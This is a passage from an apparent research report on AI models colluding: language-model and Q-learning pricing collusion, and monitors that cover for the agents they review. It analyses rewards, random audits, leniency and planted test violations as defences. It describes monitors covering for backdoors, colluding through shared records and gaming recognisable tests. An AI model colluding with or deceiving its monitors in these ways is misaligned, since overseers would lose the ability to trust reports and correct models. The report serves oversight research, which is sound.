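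Fish and colleagues tested whether the prospect of a price war kept prices up by rewinding the runs to early rounds and replacing a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. In 3,024 such trials, this raised the model's prices by an average of about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The notes therefore carried influence from one round to the next.

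The evidence that the models punished each other is weaker. With the first instruction, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its price by about 1 cent in the next round. With the second, the response was about a fifth of a cent. This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, but a seller that partly copied its rival's prices would also produce it, and such small responses may not make undercutting unprofitable.

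Later work suggests that models can collude with a price history but no private notes. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers at Mila and IBM Research tested a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without notes. It reached a profit gain of 44 per cent, even though its prices started near the competitive level. Language models can also divide a market instead of raising a common price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with persistent memory came to specialise in different products without communicating directly.

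Neither Fish and colleagues nor the Mila and IBM team tested how language models respond when they can't see their rival's actions. Both added random noise to the market and still found collusion. In the Mila and IBM experiments, however, the noise affected only demand, and each model could still see its rival's exact price. The evidence on hidden actions in these pricing experiments comes from Q-learning.

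### Does punishment keep the prices high?

High prices don't prove that two sellers are sustaining a deal. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that researchers use "algorithmic collusion" broadly for any prices above the competitive level, and more narrowly for cases where the firms' joint behaviour sustains those prices. The distinction matters to an overseer because disrupting punishment works only if punishment sustains the deal.

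Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this by repeating the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then turning learning off and examining the trained programs' behaviour. They reproduced the original pattern. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both programs returned to their earlier pricing in 98 per cent of pairs. In 92 per cent, undercutting for a single round didn't pay.

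But in a collusive equilibrium, no other departure can be profitable either. The researchers calculated that the best possible response to each program's fixed behaviour would have raised profits by an average of 17.5 per cent. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by departing. Prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they discovered these profitable departures.

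Other tests also cast doubt on the punishment explanation:

- Forcing a program to raise its price usually provoked the same drop in the rival's price as forcing it to cut.
- When programs faced a scripted partner that followed grim trigger, 77 per cent undercut it within four rounds and lost its cooperation permanently.
- In 89 per cent of pairs, the two programs would return to the same pattern of prices from any starting point, so their recovery after a price cut did not require a rule about cheating.
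- The researchers could write working punishment rules in the same format as the programs' own strategies, so the format didn't prevent the programs from learning such rules.

The first result is the least damaging, since a trigger strategy can punish any departure, including a price rise. The second shows that the programs didn't respond sensibly to a threat, but they may still have made threats themselves. The profitable deviations are the strongest evidence because programs in equilibrium would have none. Incomplete training may partly explain them. When the researchers trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best response fell to 10.4 per cent.

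*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also questions the punishment interpretation. The researchers overrode the actions of trained pricing algorithms and concluded that the algorithms were easy to fool.

The programs' cooperation also depended heavily on having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level). *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) had reported that collusion disappeared when programs faced partners from outside their training, and that further learning did not restore it. Calzolari and colleagues found a smaller and less lasting effect. The programs' profit gain fell from 75 to about 40 per cent when they were given new partners, but recovered to over 60 per cent within a few thousand rounds.

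In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, programs kept colluding when paired with new partners if the researchers had restricted the programs' strategies. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, each restricted program could see only its own last price. Such a program can't tell whether its rival has undercut it, so it can't punish undercutting. The collusion that transferred best to new partners therefore couldn't have relied on targeted punishment.

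Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, start from the opposite assumption, that threats of punishment keep prices high. They tried to remove those threats during training with a two-part method. The first part penalizes a program for choosing its prices differently depending on whether its rival has just undercut it. The penalty depends on the total variation distance between the two patterns of choice, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a program chose the higher of two prices 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 30 per cent after undercutting, the distance would be 0.6. The second part trains the program on invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and nobody retaliates.

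Together, the two parts reduced the average profit gain from 88 per cent to 0.3 per cent over 20 runs. This doesn't prove that punishment had been keeping prices high, because the invented experiences teach a program that undercutting is profitable, which could lower prices whatever the original cause. The fine tests the punishment explanation more directly, and alone it reduced collusion only partly. Programs trained with a stronger version of the fine no longer retaliated after a forced price cut. However, the invented experiences had little effect without the fine, which suggests that retaliation helped keep prices high.

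So punishment probably helps Q-learning programs keep prices high, but it isn't necessary. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite earlier experiments in which programs with no ability to punish also set prices above the competitive level. Banning threats would therefore not be enough to restore competition. The computer scientist Aaron Roth, who studied this question with four colleagues, told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out".

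An overseer probably can't infer much about language models from the collapse after rematching. Fish and colleagues' sellers weren't trained together and began each run with no shared history, yet they still reached high prices within 300 rounds. If those prices reflect a tendency in the weights, a new partner built on the same model would have the same tendency. The evidence that fear of punishment affects prices is also more direct for language models, because changing what a model wrote about price wars changed its prices. But nobody seems to have done the equivalent of the Q-learning audit by calculating whether a language model could have gained by charging a different price.

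### Telling models that they are watched

If collusion depended on a comparison of costs and benefits, telling models that someone was watching might discourage it by making detection seem more likely. The Mila and IBM researchers tested this by adding a sentence to DeepSeek's instructions. It told the model that the government was watching its behaviour, its thoughts or both for signs of collusion. Each figure in the table is the average profit gain over 20 runs, and most have a margin of error of 10 to 20 points:

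| Basic instruction | No warning | Behaviour watched | Thoughts watched | Both watched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise profit | 44% | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| The same, with a hint to cooperate | 32% | 37% | 62% | 32% |
| The same, with an order to collude | 61% | 60% | 53% | 59% |

The warning about behaviour reduced collusion by 16 points under the ordinary instruction, but the margins of error overlap. None of the warnings made much difference under an order to collude.

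The rate rose from 32 to 62 per cent when the researchers hinted at cooperation and told the model that its thoughts were being watched. Another model read this reasoning and rated it no more suggestive of collusion than before. The rise is too large to dismiss easily as noise, but it is one of nine comparisons. Warning the model that both its thoughts and its behaviour were being watched produced no rise, which makes it hard to argue that watching a model's thoughts provokes collusion.

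These experiments tested a warning that was never enforced, so the results would have given a model that learned from them no reason to heed it. The researchers also tried real fines, set by another copy of the same model acting as a "Warden". With two sellers, the average profit gain fell only from 44 to 39 per cent. With three, it rose from 15 to 31 per cent. But the Warden's instructions were to fine the firms as little as possible, and the fines took only about 3 to 4 per cent of profits, so c in the mutual review game barely changed.

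The small DeepSeek model was also not very good at setting prices. When it had the market to itself and was told to maximise profit, it got only 72 per cent of the way to the best available result. When told to avoid collusion, it raised prices even further and lost profit. GPT-5.4's profit gain, by contrast, was 20 per cent by default and fell to zero when the researchers told it to avoid collusion. They did not report how it reacted to being watched, so the effect of a warning on a more capable model remains unknown.

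### From rival sellers to a monitor and an agent

The pricing experiments show that AI systems can reach mutually profitable behaviour without an agreement or a private channel, and that a text record can be enough to link their choices over time. Both findings plausibly apply to models that review each other. How far the experiments' other results apply depends on how closely the review arrangement resembles a market.

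A seller can always retaliate against its rival by cutting its own price. An agent that never reviews its monitor's work can't retaliate by ceasing to cover for the monitor, so it can't punish the monitor for reporting it unless it controls something else the monitor values. The mutual review game is therefore much more like the pricing experiments than ordinary one-way monitoring is.

Sellers also see their profit after every round, so they can tell whether high prices are working. A monitor usually gets no such figure, so if it covers for an agent and nothing happens, it has no obvious way to learn that the choice was worthwhile, unless training rewards it for verdicts of no wrongdoing. This makes it harder for a monitor to discover a beneficial exchange by trial and error, though it may have already learned about reciprocity from its training data.

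Another difference is that a seller can charge a high price without breaking any instruction, while a monitor that covers for a violation is directly contradicting its job. GPT-5.4's response suggests that a capable model may stop colluding when its instructions clearly forbid it. But an overseer shouldn't rely on a model's assurance that it won't collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, although GPT-4 sellers had kept prices high in their experiments.

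No experiment seems to have directly tested a language-model agent and a monitor that meet repeatedly, see each other's choices imperfectly and can repay or punish them. The Warden had a role close to a monitor's, but the sellers had nothing to offer it, and the researchers did not test whether it recognised collusion and let it pass. Rivera and colleagues studied monitors that knowingly covered for the models they reviewed, but each review was independent. In the peer-preservation experiments, the model read about an earlier relationship with its peer but played no further rounds with it.

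Researchers could test the theory directly by having two models review each other over many rounds, with a noisy record of what each had done. In some runs, they would replace one model with a scripted partner that always reported the other model. A model that was trading favours should stop covering for this partner, while a model with a strong enough shared goal would continue. The researchers could then erase the record. If the favour-trading model went back to covering until it saw new reports, that would show that its memory of the partner's behaviour had kept it punishing the partner.

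## Can rewards for reporting break the deal?

An overseer can weaken a deal by raising r, the reward a monitor gives up when it covers. In the mutual review game, raising r from 2 to 8 brings a monitor's total loss from covering to c = 8 + 2 = 10. This equals b, so two models can't keep the deal at any δ below 1.

### What silence is worth

The economic theory of corruptible supervisors began with *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper whose final version appeared in 1986. It describes an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent, who correspond to the overseer, the monitor and the agent in this report. In one example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the employer, who can't check the pieces. If the worker can't secretly pay the engineer, a fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to lie, and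 the employer can cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults.

Secret payments ruin this arrangement. A reported fault costs the worker money but the engineer nothing, so both gain if the worker pays the engineer a little to overlook it. In this extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless and the employer would do better not to hire an engineer. To prevent this by rewarding reports, the employer would have to pay the engineer at least as much for each reported fault as the worker loses by it, because the worker could outbid any smaller reward.

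Tirole argues that these payments are seldom money, since money leaves evidence. For example, workers avoid strikes and complaints under a lenient foreman, and defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with. No court would enforce such exchanges, but people who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce them without one. Tirole also suggests that organisations run on impersonal rules partly because a supervisor without discretion has little to offer in such an exchange. An overseer could tell monitors to report every deleted test, whatever they think of its importance, but would then lose the benefit of their judgement.

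### Paying for false reports

The main drawback of setting r = 8 is that a monitor can also earn the reward by reporting work that has nothing wrong with it. The reward itself costs the overseer hardly any money, because it is given in training.

Suppose the overseer checks one report in ten, and a monitor caught making a false report loses 20 and gets no reward. With r = 2, a false report earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 on average, so it isn't worth making. With r = 8, which is enough to end the deal, a false report earns 5.2, so it becomes worthwhile to report everything unless the overseer checks at least two reports in seven. Checking that many may be manageable while reports are rare, but the reward encourages monitors to report more often. People at Anthropic already read very few of the transcripts that its monitors flag, so other AI models would have to do most of the checking.

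A monitor can also extort payment from an innocent agent by threatening to report it falsely. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) discusses this possibility, but its main model rewards accuracy instead of reports. The monitor loses its wage if the overseer catches it misreporting in either direction, so it has no reason to report innocent work. However, the wage has to be large. If the overseer catches one false verdict in ten, a monitor with a wage of 75 expects to lose only 7.5 by covering for a guilty agent.

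### Rewards that only the monitor knows

An attempt to bribe a monitor into silence can fail if the briber doesn't know the smallest bribe the monitor would accept. Laffont and Martimort showed in 1997 that private information can limit collusion in this way. Ortner and Chassang add that the overseer can create this private information by varying monitors' wages at random and telling each monitor only its own wage.

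Suppose a violation raises the agent's payoff by 7.5 and a report lowers it by 10, so the monitor's silence is worth 10 to the agent. The agent makes the monitor a single offer. Let t be the reward the monitor expects to lose by covering for the agent, so it accepts any offer above t.

If the agent knows that the reward t is 7.5, it offers the monitor a bribe of just over 7.5 and keeps about 2.5 of the 10. The bribe uses up everything the agent gained from the violation, so the violation isn't worth committing. If the agent knew that the reward was any lower, the violation would be worth committing.

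Now suppose the overseer secretly draws the reward t uniformly between 0 and 10. An offer of x succeeds with probability x/10 and leaves the agent 10 − x, so the agent expects to keep x(10 − x)/10. Its best offer is 5, which succeeds half the time and again leaves it 2.5 on average. This deters the violation equally well with an average reward of 5 instead of 7.5.

The overseer can do better still with a different distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that the reward is t or less. An offer of t leaves the agent (10 − t)F(t) on average, and this must not exceed 2.5 for any offer. So

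F(t) ≤ 2.5/(10 − t).

Lower rewards mean a higher F, so the cheapest distribution meets this limit exactly: F(t) = 2.5/(10 − t) for t from 0 to 7.5, where F reaches 1. A quarter of monitors get no reward, and nobody gets more than 7.5. The average reward is the integral of 1 − F(t) from 0 to 7.5, which is

7.5 − 2.5 ln 4 ≈ 4.03.

This is 46 per cent less than the reward of 7.5 that the agent knew about. A simpler scheme gives three quarters of monitors 7.5 and the rest nothing, for an average of about 5.6. Ortner and Chassang compare it to Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who couldn't tell the officers from ordinary inspectors had to either offer a bribe large enough for anyone to accept or risk arrest.

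These schemes deter violations, but they don't stop all bribery once a violation has happened. Under the cheapest distribution, a quarter of monitors will accept a bribe of almost nothing. If agents commit violations by mistake or regardless of penalties, a reward of 10 for every monitor blocks every bribe, while random rewards let some through.

Secrecy also matters in the mutual review game. Suppose the overseer draws r separately for each model in each round, as either 0 or 8 with equal odds, so that a model gives up either 2 or 10 by covering for the other. If both models can see the draws, they can agree to cover only when they would give up 2. Each then averages 4, and the deal holds when δ ≥ 1/3. With a fixed reward of 4, each model would also average 4, but the deal would require δ ≥ 0.6. Visible draws would therefore make a deal easier to keep, though it would cover only half the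 violations. If the draws are secret, a model can't tell whether its partner reported because of a high reward or because it broke the deal. Patient models might get around this by allowing each other a quota of reports.

### A bonus that makes every bribe a bad bet

In Ortner and Chassang's model, the overseer controls only the monitor's pay. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) prove in *Sweet Lemons* that an overseer that can also adjust the agent's payments could in theory eliminate collusion without paying the monitor anything on average.

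In a version of their example, the agent and the monitor each report whether there was a violation, and both lose heavily if their answers differ. A false verdict of "clean" is worth 10 to the agent. Before each case, the overseer tosses a coin to choose "clean" or "violation" as the bonus verdict and tells only the monitor which it is. If both report the bonus verdict, the monitor gains 5.5 and the agent loses 11. If both report the other verdict, the monitor loses 5.5 and the agent gains 11. When both are truthful, these payments average zero.

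Suppose there was a violation and the agent offers the monitor a bribe to also say "clean". If "clean" is the bonus verdict, the monitor gains 11 by switching, so it accepts. The agent loses 22 in payments and gains only 10 from the lie, so it is 12 worse off before it pays the bribe. If "violation" is the bonus verdict, the agent would gain 32 from switching, but the monitor would lose 11, so the bribe would have to be at least 11.

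The monitor therefore accepts a bribe below 11 only when the switch hurts the agent. It always accepts a bribe above 11, but the agent's average gain from switching is (32 − 12)/2 = 10, so the agent loses on average. This resembles a used-car market in which a low price attracts only bad cars, or "lemons".

The proof requires that bribes can't depend on the payments the agent and monitor later receive. Models that trade favours repeatedly could violate this condition. If the agent sees its own payment, it learns which verdict carried the bonus and can base its repayment to the monitor on that. The two could then choose to lie only when "violation" carries the bonus, which would be worth 21 to them together. To prevent this, the overseer would have to hide the agent's payments from the agent for as long as its relationship with the monitor lasted.

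### When the monitor already has secrets

Ortner and Chassang warn that random rewards can backfire when monitors differ in how reluctant they are to lie and an agent does not know how reluctant a particular monitor is.

Suppose first that monitors have no such reluctance, and that a monitor's silence is worth 10 to the agent. If every monitor would get 4 for reporting, the agent pays 4 for silence and keeps 6. If half the monitors would get 8 and the other half nothing, the agent's best offer is almost nothing. Only the monitors with no reward accept it, which leaves the agent 5 on average, so randomizing the reward helps the overseer in this case.

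Suppose that covering also costs each monitor a private amount between 0 and 10, and that most monitors are near the top of this range. The probability that the amount is below x is (x/10)². Against a fixed reward of 4, the agent's best offer is 8. Only 16 per cent of monitors accept, so the agent expects to keep 0.32. Against rewards of 0 and 8, its best offer is about 6.7. This is too little for any monitor with the high reward, but 44 per cent of monitors with no reward accept, and the agent expects to keep 0.74. Randomizing the reward more than doubles the agent's expected gain because monitors with no reward accept smaller bribes.

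Roughly, random rewards help when most monitors are only slightly reluctant and hurt when most are very reluctant. Ortner and Chassang prove that random rewards help whenever the agent's best offer against a fixed reward is no more than half of what the monitor's silence is worth.

Nobody knows how reluctance is distributed among AI monitors. Random rewards may be well suited to monitors that are copies of one model. The copies probably have similar reluctance, and an agent built from the same model might be able to estimate it. The reward would then be the main thing the agent didn't know.

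An overseer can also use its own records to choose rewards. If rewards already vary, it can compare how often monitors report at each reward level, then shift slightly towards the pattern of rewards that would have produced more reports from the same agents. Ortner and Chassang prove that such a shift reduces violations under their assumptions. Comparing total reports before and after a change is much less reliable, because reports could fall either because there are fewer violations or because monitors are hiding more of them.

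### Heavier penalties and idle monitors

Instead of rewarding the monitor more, the overseer could punish the agent more severely for a reported violation. This strengthens an existing deal, because a model gains more from being covered for when the penalty is heavier. If the penalty rises by 10, b rises from 10 to 20 while c stays at 4, and the threshold for δ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. This calculation assumes that the heavier penalty doesn't prevent any violations.

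Heavier penalties can also weaken a monitor that isn't colluding. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which an agent (the "solver") chooses whether to behave well and a monitor (the "auditor") chooses whether to check. Checking takes effort, so the monitor would rather not check when it expects good behaviour, but an agent that expects no checks would rather misbehave.

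For typical payoffs, the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both choose at random and each is indifferent between its options. Suppose misbehaviour gains the agent 2 and costs it 10 if the monitor checks. The agent is indifferent when

2 = 10 × (probability of a check),

so the monitor checks 20 per cent of the time. The monitor gets 8 for catching misbehaviour, loses 2 for challenging good work and pays 1 for every check. If h is the share of good work, the monitor is indifferent when

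8(1 − h) − 2h − 1 = 0,

which gives h = 70 per cent.

If the overseer doubles the penalty from 10 to 20, checks fall to 10 per cent, because fewer checks now keep the agent indifferent. Good behaviour stays at 70 per cent, because it depends only on the monitor's payoffs. The share of work that is bad and unchecked therefore rises from 24 to 27 per cent. If the overseer instead raises the reward for a catch from 8 to 18, good behaviour rises to 85 per cent and unchecked bad work falls to 12 per cent.

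Models in training may not settle at this equilibrium, because each changes its behaviour in response to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards during training, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, as both agent and monitor. The agent wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The monitor then wrote one test intended to expose a bug or stayed silent. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well earlier choices had served the overseer's aims. The controller treated an undetected wrong answer as the worst outcome.

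The agent started by giving wrong answers in 61.9 per cent of attempts at held-out problems, counting refusals as attempts. These were the rates after training:

| Training method | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and monitor, rewards adjusted | 28.6% |
| Agent and monitor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Agent and monitor, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Agent alone | 62.2% |

Much of the improvement came from the agent declining problems it was more likely to fail. When the researchers forced it to attempt every problem, it failed 86 per cent of those it would have declined, compared with 58 per cent overall. On a separate set of programming-contest problems, it gave wrong answers to 57 per cent, compared with 84 per cent after training with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences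 may be due to luck.

In the run with fixed default rewards, the monitor became idle, as the theory describes. Just over halfway through training, it stayed silent 99.7 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the agent's improvement, which left fewer mistakes to catch. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the agent still got about 60 per cent of held-out problems wrong at the end. A monitor this small may have struggled to write tests that exposed real bugs, in which case checking would rarely have been worthwhile.

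This monitor had stopped looking for violations, so it wasn't covering for the agent. An overseer would still have seen almost only clean verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending a random share of unflagged answers to an outside judge and penalising the monitor for violations it missed, which would give it a reason to keep looking.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities often break cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of the truck maker MAN, which revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. However, Motta and Polo found in 2003 that leniency also makes joining a cartel less risky, because it reduces the fines that members can expect. Spagnolo went further and proposed using the other members' fines to reward the first firm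 to confess.

In the mutual review game, it would take a very large reward to make a patient model confess. At δ = 0.9 with perfect observation, keeping the deal is worth 60 to each model and breaking it is worth 10, so the reward for confessing must exceed 50. At δ = 0.5, keeping the deal is worth only 12, so any reward above 2 is enough. Noise also reduces the reward needed. If the models see only the sharp log and end the deal permanently at the first reopening, the deal is worth 31.6 at δ = 0.9, and a reward of about 22 will break it.

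Leniency can also work without a reward if each model fears that the other will confess first. Suppose a model loses 200 if its partner confesses first, and model A thinks that B will confess in this round with probability x. Staying silent is worth at most 60(1 − x) − 200x to A. If A can confess first, it avoids the penalty and gets 10(1 − x), since B covers for it only if B wasn't about to confess. A does better to confess when x is above 0.2. But if both models are confident that the other will stay silent, immunity alone doesn't change anything. Copies of one model might have good reason to be confident of this.

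Colluders could profit from a generous reward by colluding, having one confess, and then swapping roles. Spagnolo's proposal prevents this by taking the reward out of the partner's penalty, so the pair can't profit overall. But this works only if the penalty matters to the partner, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that developers can easily copy or reset a model, which may erase its record.

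Confessions from AI models would also be hard to verify. A firm can hand over emails, but a model may have little to offer except its own account. A model may have learned to collude without representing collusion internally, in which case it has nothing to confess. As with rewards for reports, a model could invent a deal and accuse an innocent partner.

### Protecting a monitor from retaliation

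A monitor may stay silent because it expects the agent to punish it for reporting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show that an overseer can make this worse by acting on reports too consistently.

If the overseer investigates after every report and never otherwise, an agent under investigation knows that the monitor reported it. The agent can threaten enormous harm if reported, and if the monitor believes the threat and stays silent, the agent never has to carry it out. The overseer can solve this by garbling its response, leaving some reports uninvestigated and investigating some agents that the monitor has cleared, so the agent can't tell what prompted an investigation.

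In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, the agent gains 5 from misconduct and loses 10 if it is guilty and investigated. The monitor gains 4 if the overseer investigates a guilty agent that the monitor reported, and 1 if the monitor didn't report it. The agent loses 20 for each unit of harm it does to the monitor. Under the best policy, the overseer investigates after 50 per cent of reports and about 5 per cent of clean verdicts.

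The 50 per cent investigation rate makes misconduct unprofitable if the monitor reports it, because the agent's expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The 5 per cent rate makes it unprofitable to silence the monitor. The agent would have to threaten about 4.3 units of harm, and would itself lose 87 by inflicting it. It would have to carry out the threat after about 5 per cent of clean verdicts, even though the monitor had obeyed. The agent would lose about 4.5 on average from doing this and another 0.5 from the investigations themselves, which would cancel its gain of 5.

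Garbling can hurt honest agents by subjecting them to investigation even after the monitor has cleared them, and if it hurts them enough, behaving honestly becomes less attractive. A monitor that wants to harm an innocent agent can also use the uncertainty to conceal a false report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore recommend first finding a policy under which monitors are willing to report, then raising the investigation rates for reports and clean verdicts in proportion. An overseer might start by investigating 10 per cent of reports and 2 per cent of clean verdicts, then move to 50 and 10 per cent. It couldn't judge the first policy by the number of reports alone, because a low number is compatible with any amount of misconduct.

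How well this applies to AI models depends on what the agent can do to the monitor. If the agent can't reward or harm the monitor, there is no retaliation to prevent. In the mutual review game, the agent can retaliate by withdrawing cover, which raises its own payoff by 4 in that round. Garbling therefore doesn't make retaliation hurt the agent the way it does in the example. Garbling would still weaken the deal, as other false alarms do.

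### What a reward means to a trained model

In all these theories, a monitor compares what it would get from each choice. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" in a narrower sense. A model is incentivized towards a behaviour if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Once training is over, a monitor may get nothing for a correct report. In that case, it received the reward of 8 only during training, which may have left it disposed to report.

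Training can reinforce only what a model does, so if a monitor never reports a violation during training, raising the reward for reports changes nothing. The overseer would first have to get it to report some violations, for example by having it imitate honest reviews.

Random rewards work differently from fixed ones only if the monitor sees the reward before it gives its verdict. Otherwise, training averages over the draws, and a reward of 0 or 8 has much the same effect as a fixed reward of 4. If the monitor does see the reward, it may learn to report when the reward is high and cover when it is low. It might then cover when it later works without rewards. Leniency raises a similar problem. Because confessions are rare, the overseer would have to stage collusive deals in training, and the monitor might learn to confess to deals that never existed.

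The overseer could instead promise a reward in the monitor's instructions. A model might respond much as people would, since its training data contain many examples of people responding to incentives. But in the nearest evidence, where researchers warned pricing models about surveillance, the effects were small and inconsistent. If the overseer never delivered the reward, any model that learned from experience would also learn to ignore its promises.

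A monitor that shares the agent's goal is harder to influence with rewards. If it gives the agent's gain 1.5 times the weight of its own, the overseer has to raise r to 13 to stop it covering, and with checks on one report in ten, a false report would then earn almost 10. Random rewards do no better, because Ortner and Chassang assume that a monitor benefits from covering only if someone pays it, and this monitor would cover without payment. Rivera and colleagues' experiments suggest that retraining is more promising. However, their most effective methods taught the monitors by example, and it isn't clear that rewarding correct verdicts would have the same effect.

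## What do secret tests, random audits and reassignment achieve?

An overseer can randomise which cases it audits, when it plants a violation and which models it pairs, as well as the monitor's reward. Random pairing disrupts collusion only when the models are trading favours. Audits and planted violations can also expose a monitor that covers for the agent because it shares the agent's goal.

### Audits that the models can't predict

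A penalty deters a monitor from covering only if the monitor expects the overseer to find out. In the mutual review game, raising the audit rate q from 0.1 to 0.4 brings c to 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10, which equals b and ends the deal at any δ below 1. Auditing one case in a hundred with a penalty of 800 would have the same effect. A penalty that large is easy to set in training, but a model may not respond to it 40 times as strongly as to a penalty of 20.

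The calculation assumes that the models don't know which rounds the overseer will audit. Suppose the overseer still audits four rounds in ten, but on a timetable that the models know. A model that covered in an audited round would lose 2 + 20 = 22, so both models report in those rounds. In the other six rounds, a model that covers forgoes only the reward of 2, and each model gets 8 when both cover. At δ = 0.9 this deal holds, and each model averages 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 per round. The same number of audits would have ended the deal if the models couldn't predict them.

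Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat agreed the dates of pollution audits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls or run its boiler more gently on the day (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). To check the auditors, the researchers sent inspectors without warning. The auditors knew that the inspectors would recheck 20 per cent of their readings, but not which ones.

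An overseer of AI models can announce the audit rate but randomly select the cases to audit only after the monitor has given its verdict, so the monitor can't predict which cases will be audited.

### Paying a monitor to find planted violations

Finding rare violations through audits takes a lot of work, because most of what a monitor passes is innocent. Suppose 100 cases in 100,000 contain a violation. To recheck 40 per cent of the violations that a monitor might have covered for, the overseer has to audit about 40,000 cases. It could instead plant 67 violations of its own, so that about 40 per cent of the violations the monitor sees are tests to which the overseer already knows the right answer. If the monitor can't tell which violations are tests, it again runs a 40 per cent risk of the penalty when it covers for one, and c is again 10.

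*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) analyses how to pay a monitor who is secretly tested. It begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count either. In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob then has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

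The general version has an agent who does the work and a monitor who can check it at a cost of 1:

1. The overseer secretly tells the agent what to do. With probability μ it asks for good work, and otherwise it asks for a violation.
2. The monitor doesn't know what the overseer asked for. It either checks the work or guesses.
3. The monitor reports the work as clean or as a violation.
4. The overseer pays the monitor only if the report matches the request. It pays 1/μ for a correct "clean" and 1/(1 − μ) for a correct "violation".

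If the overseer asks for a violation one time in ten, μ is 0.9 and the payments are about 1.11 for a correct "clean" and 10 for a correct "violation". A monitor that checks every case earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of checking. A monitor that always gives the same answer without looking also earns 1 on average, whether that answer is "clean" (0.9 × 1.11) or "violation" (0.1 × 10). Checking is therefore as good as guessing, and larger payments make it better. If the overseer doubles both payments, checking earns 3 after its cost and guessing earns 2.

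The agent's pay depends on the monitor's report, so the agent has a reason to work when the overseer asks it to. Rarer tests waste less of the agent's work but require larger payments to the monitor. If the overseer tests one case in a hundred, it has to pay the monitor 100 for a correct report of "violation".

Rahman points out that many organisations already use tests of this kind. American police departments left wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Companies that pay people online to judge image quality slip in some images whose quality they already know.

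The theory also addresses the problem that every monitor seems to need another monitor. Tests can discourage any departure from honest monitoring that changes the monitor's reports. Other departures don't need to be prevented, because the monitor still catches the same violations whatever the agent does.

### Tests have to look real

Rahman's monitor is tempted to be lazy, whereas a colluding monitor has already seen the violation and has to decide whether to report it. Because the contract pays for matching the overseer's request, a monitor gets nothing for reporting a real violation and 1.11 for letting it pass.

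A monitor that can't distinguish real violations from tests still does best to report both. Suppose tests make up half of the violations it sees. Reporting a violation then earns it 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, while letting it pass earns about 0.56. If the monitor recognises the tests, however, the contract rewards it for covering up every real violation. An overseer using this contract should therefore also reward reports of real violations that an audit confirms.

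Even a few recognisable tests weaken the deterrent. If the monitor can identify half of the 67 planted violations as tests, only a quarter of the remaining violations are tests, so c falls from 10 to 7 and the deal holds when δ ≥ 0.7. The monitor can also report every test it recognises, so its test record overstates how reliably it reports real violations.

If the tests do look real, a fairly small number can expose occasional covering. A monitor that covers for 10 per cent of violations, and otherwise reports them all, gets through one test with probability 0.9. The chance that 30 tests catch it at least once is

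1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

Secret tests can reveal a colluding monitor only if they include the kinds of violation it covers for. Rivera and colleagues trained monitors that covered for backdoors in Python but not in other languages, so no number of tests in other languages would have revealed the collusion.

Honest mistakes also make the result harder to interpret. One of Anthropic's monitors missed 28 per cent of its synthetic test cases. If a monitor with that honest miss rate also covered for a tenth of the violations it recognised, it would fail about 35 per cent of its tests. Thirty tests would seldom reveal the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the overseer would need about 250 tests and would already have to know the honest miss rate.

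An overseer that plants violations gives up good work and has to keep the violations from doing damage. Rahman suggests asking the agent for a change that doesn't affect the work instead, such as wearing a different colour of socks. That would show whether the monitor was paying attention. But a monitor that covers for violations has no reason to conceal a change of socks, so the overseer would learn little about collusion.

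### When the agent tells the monitor

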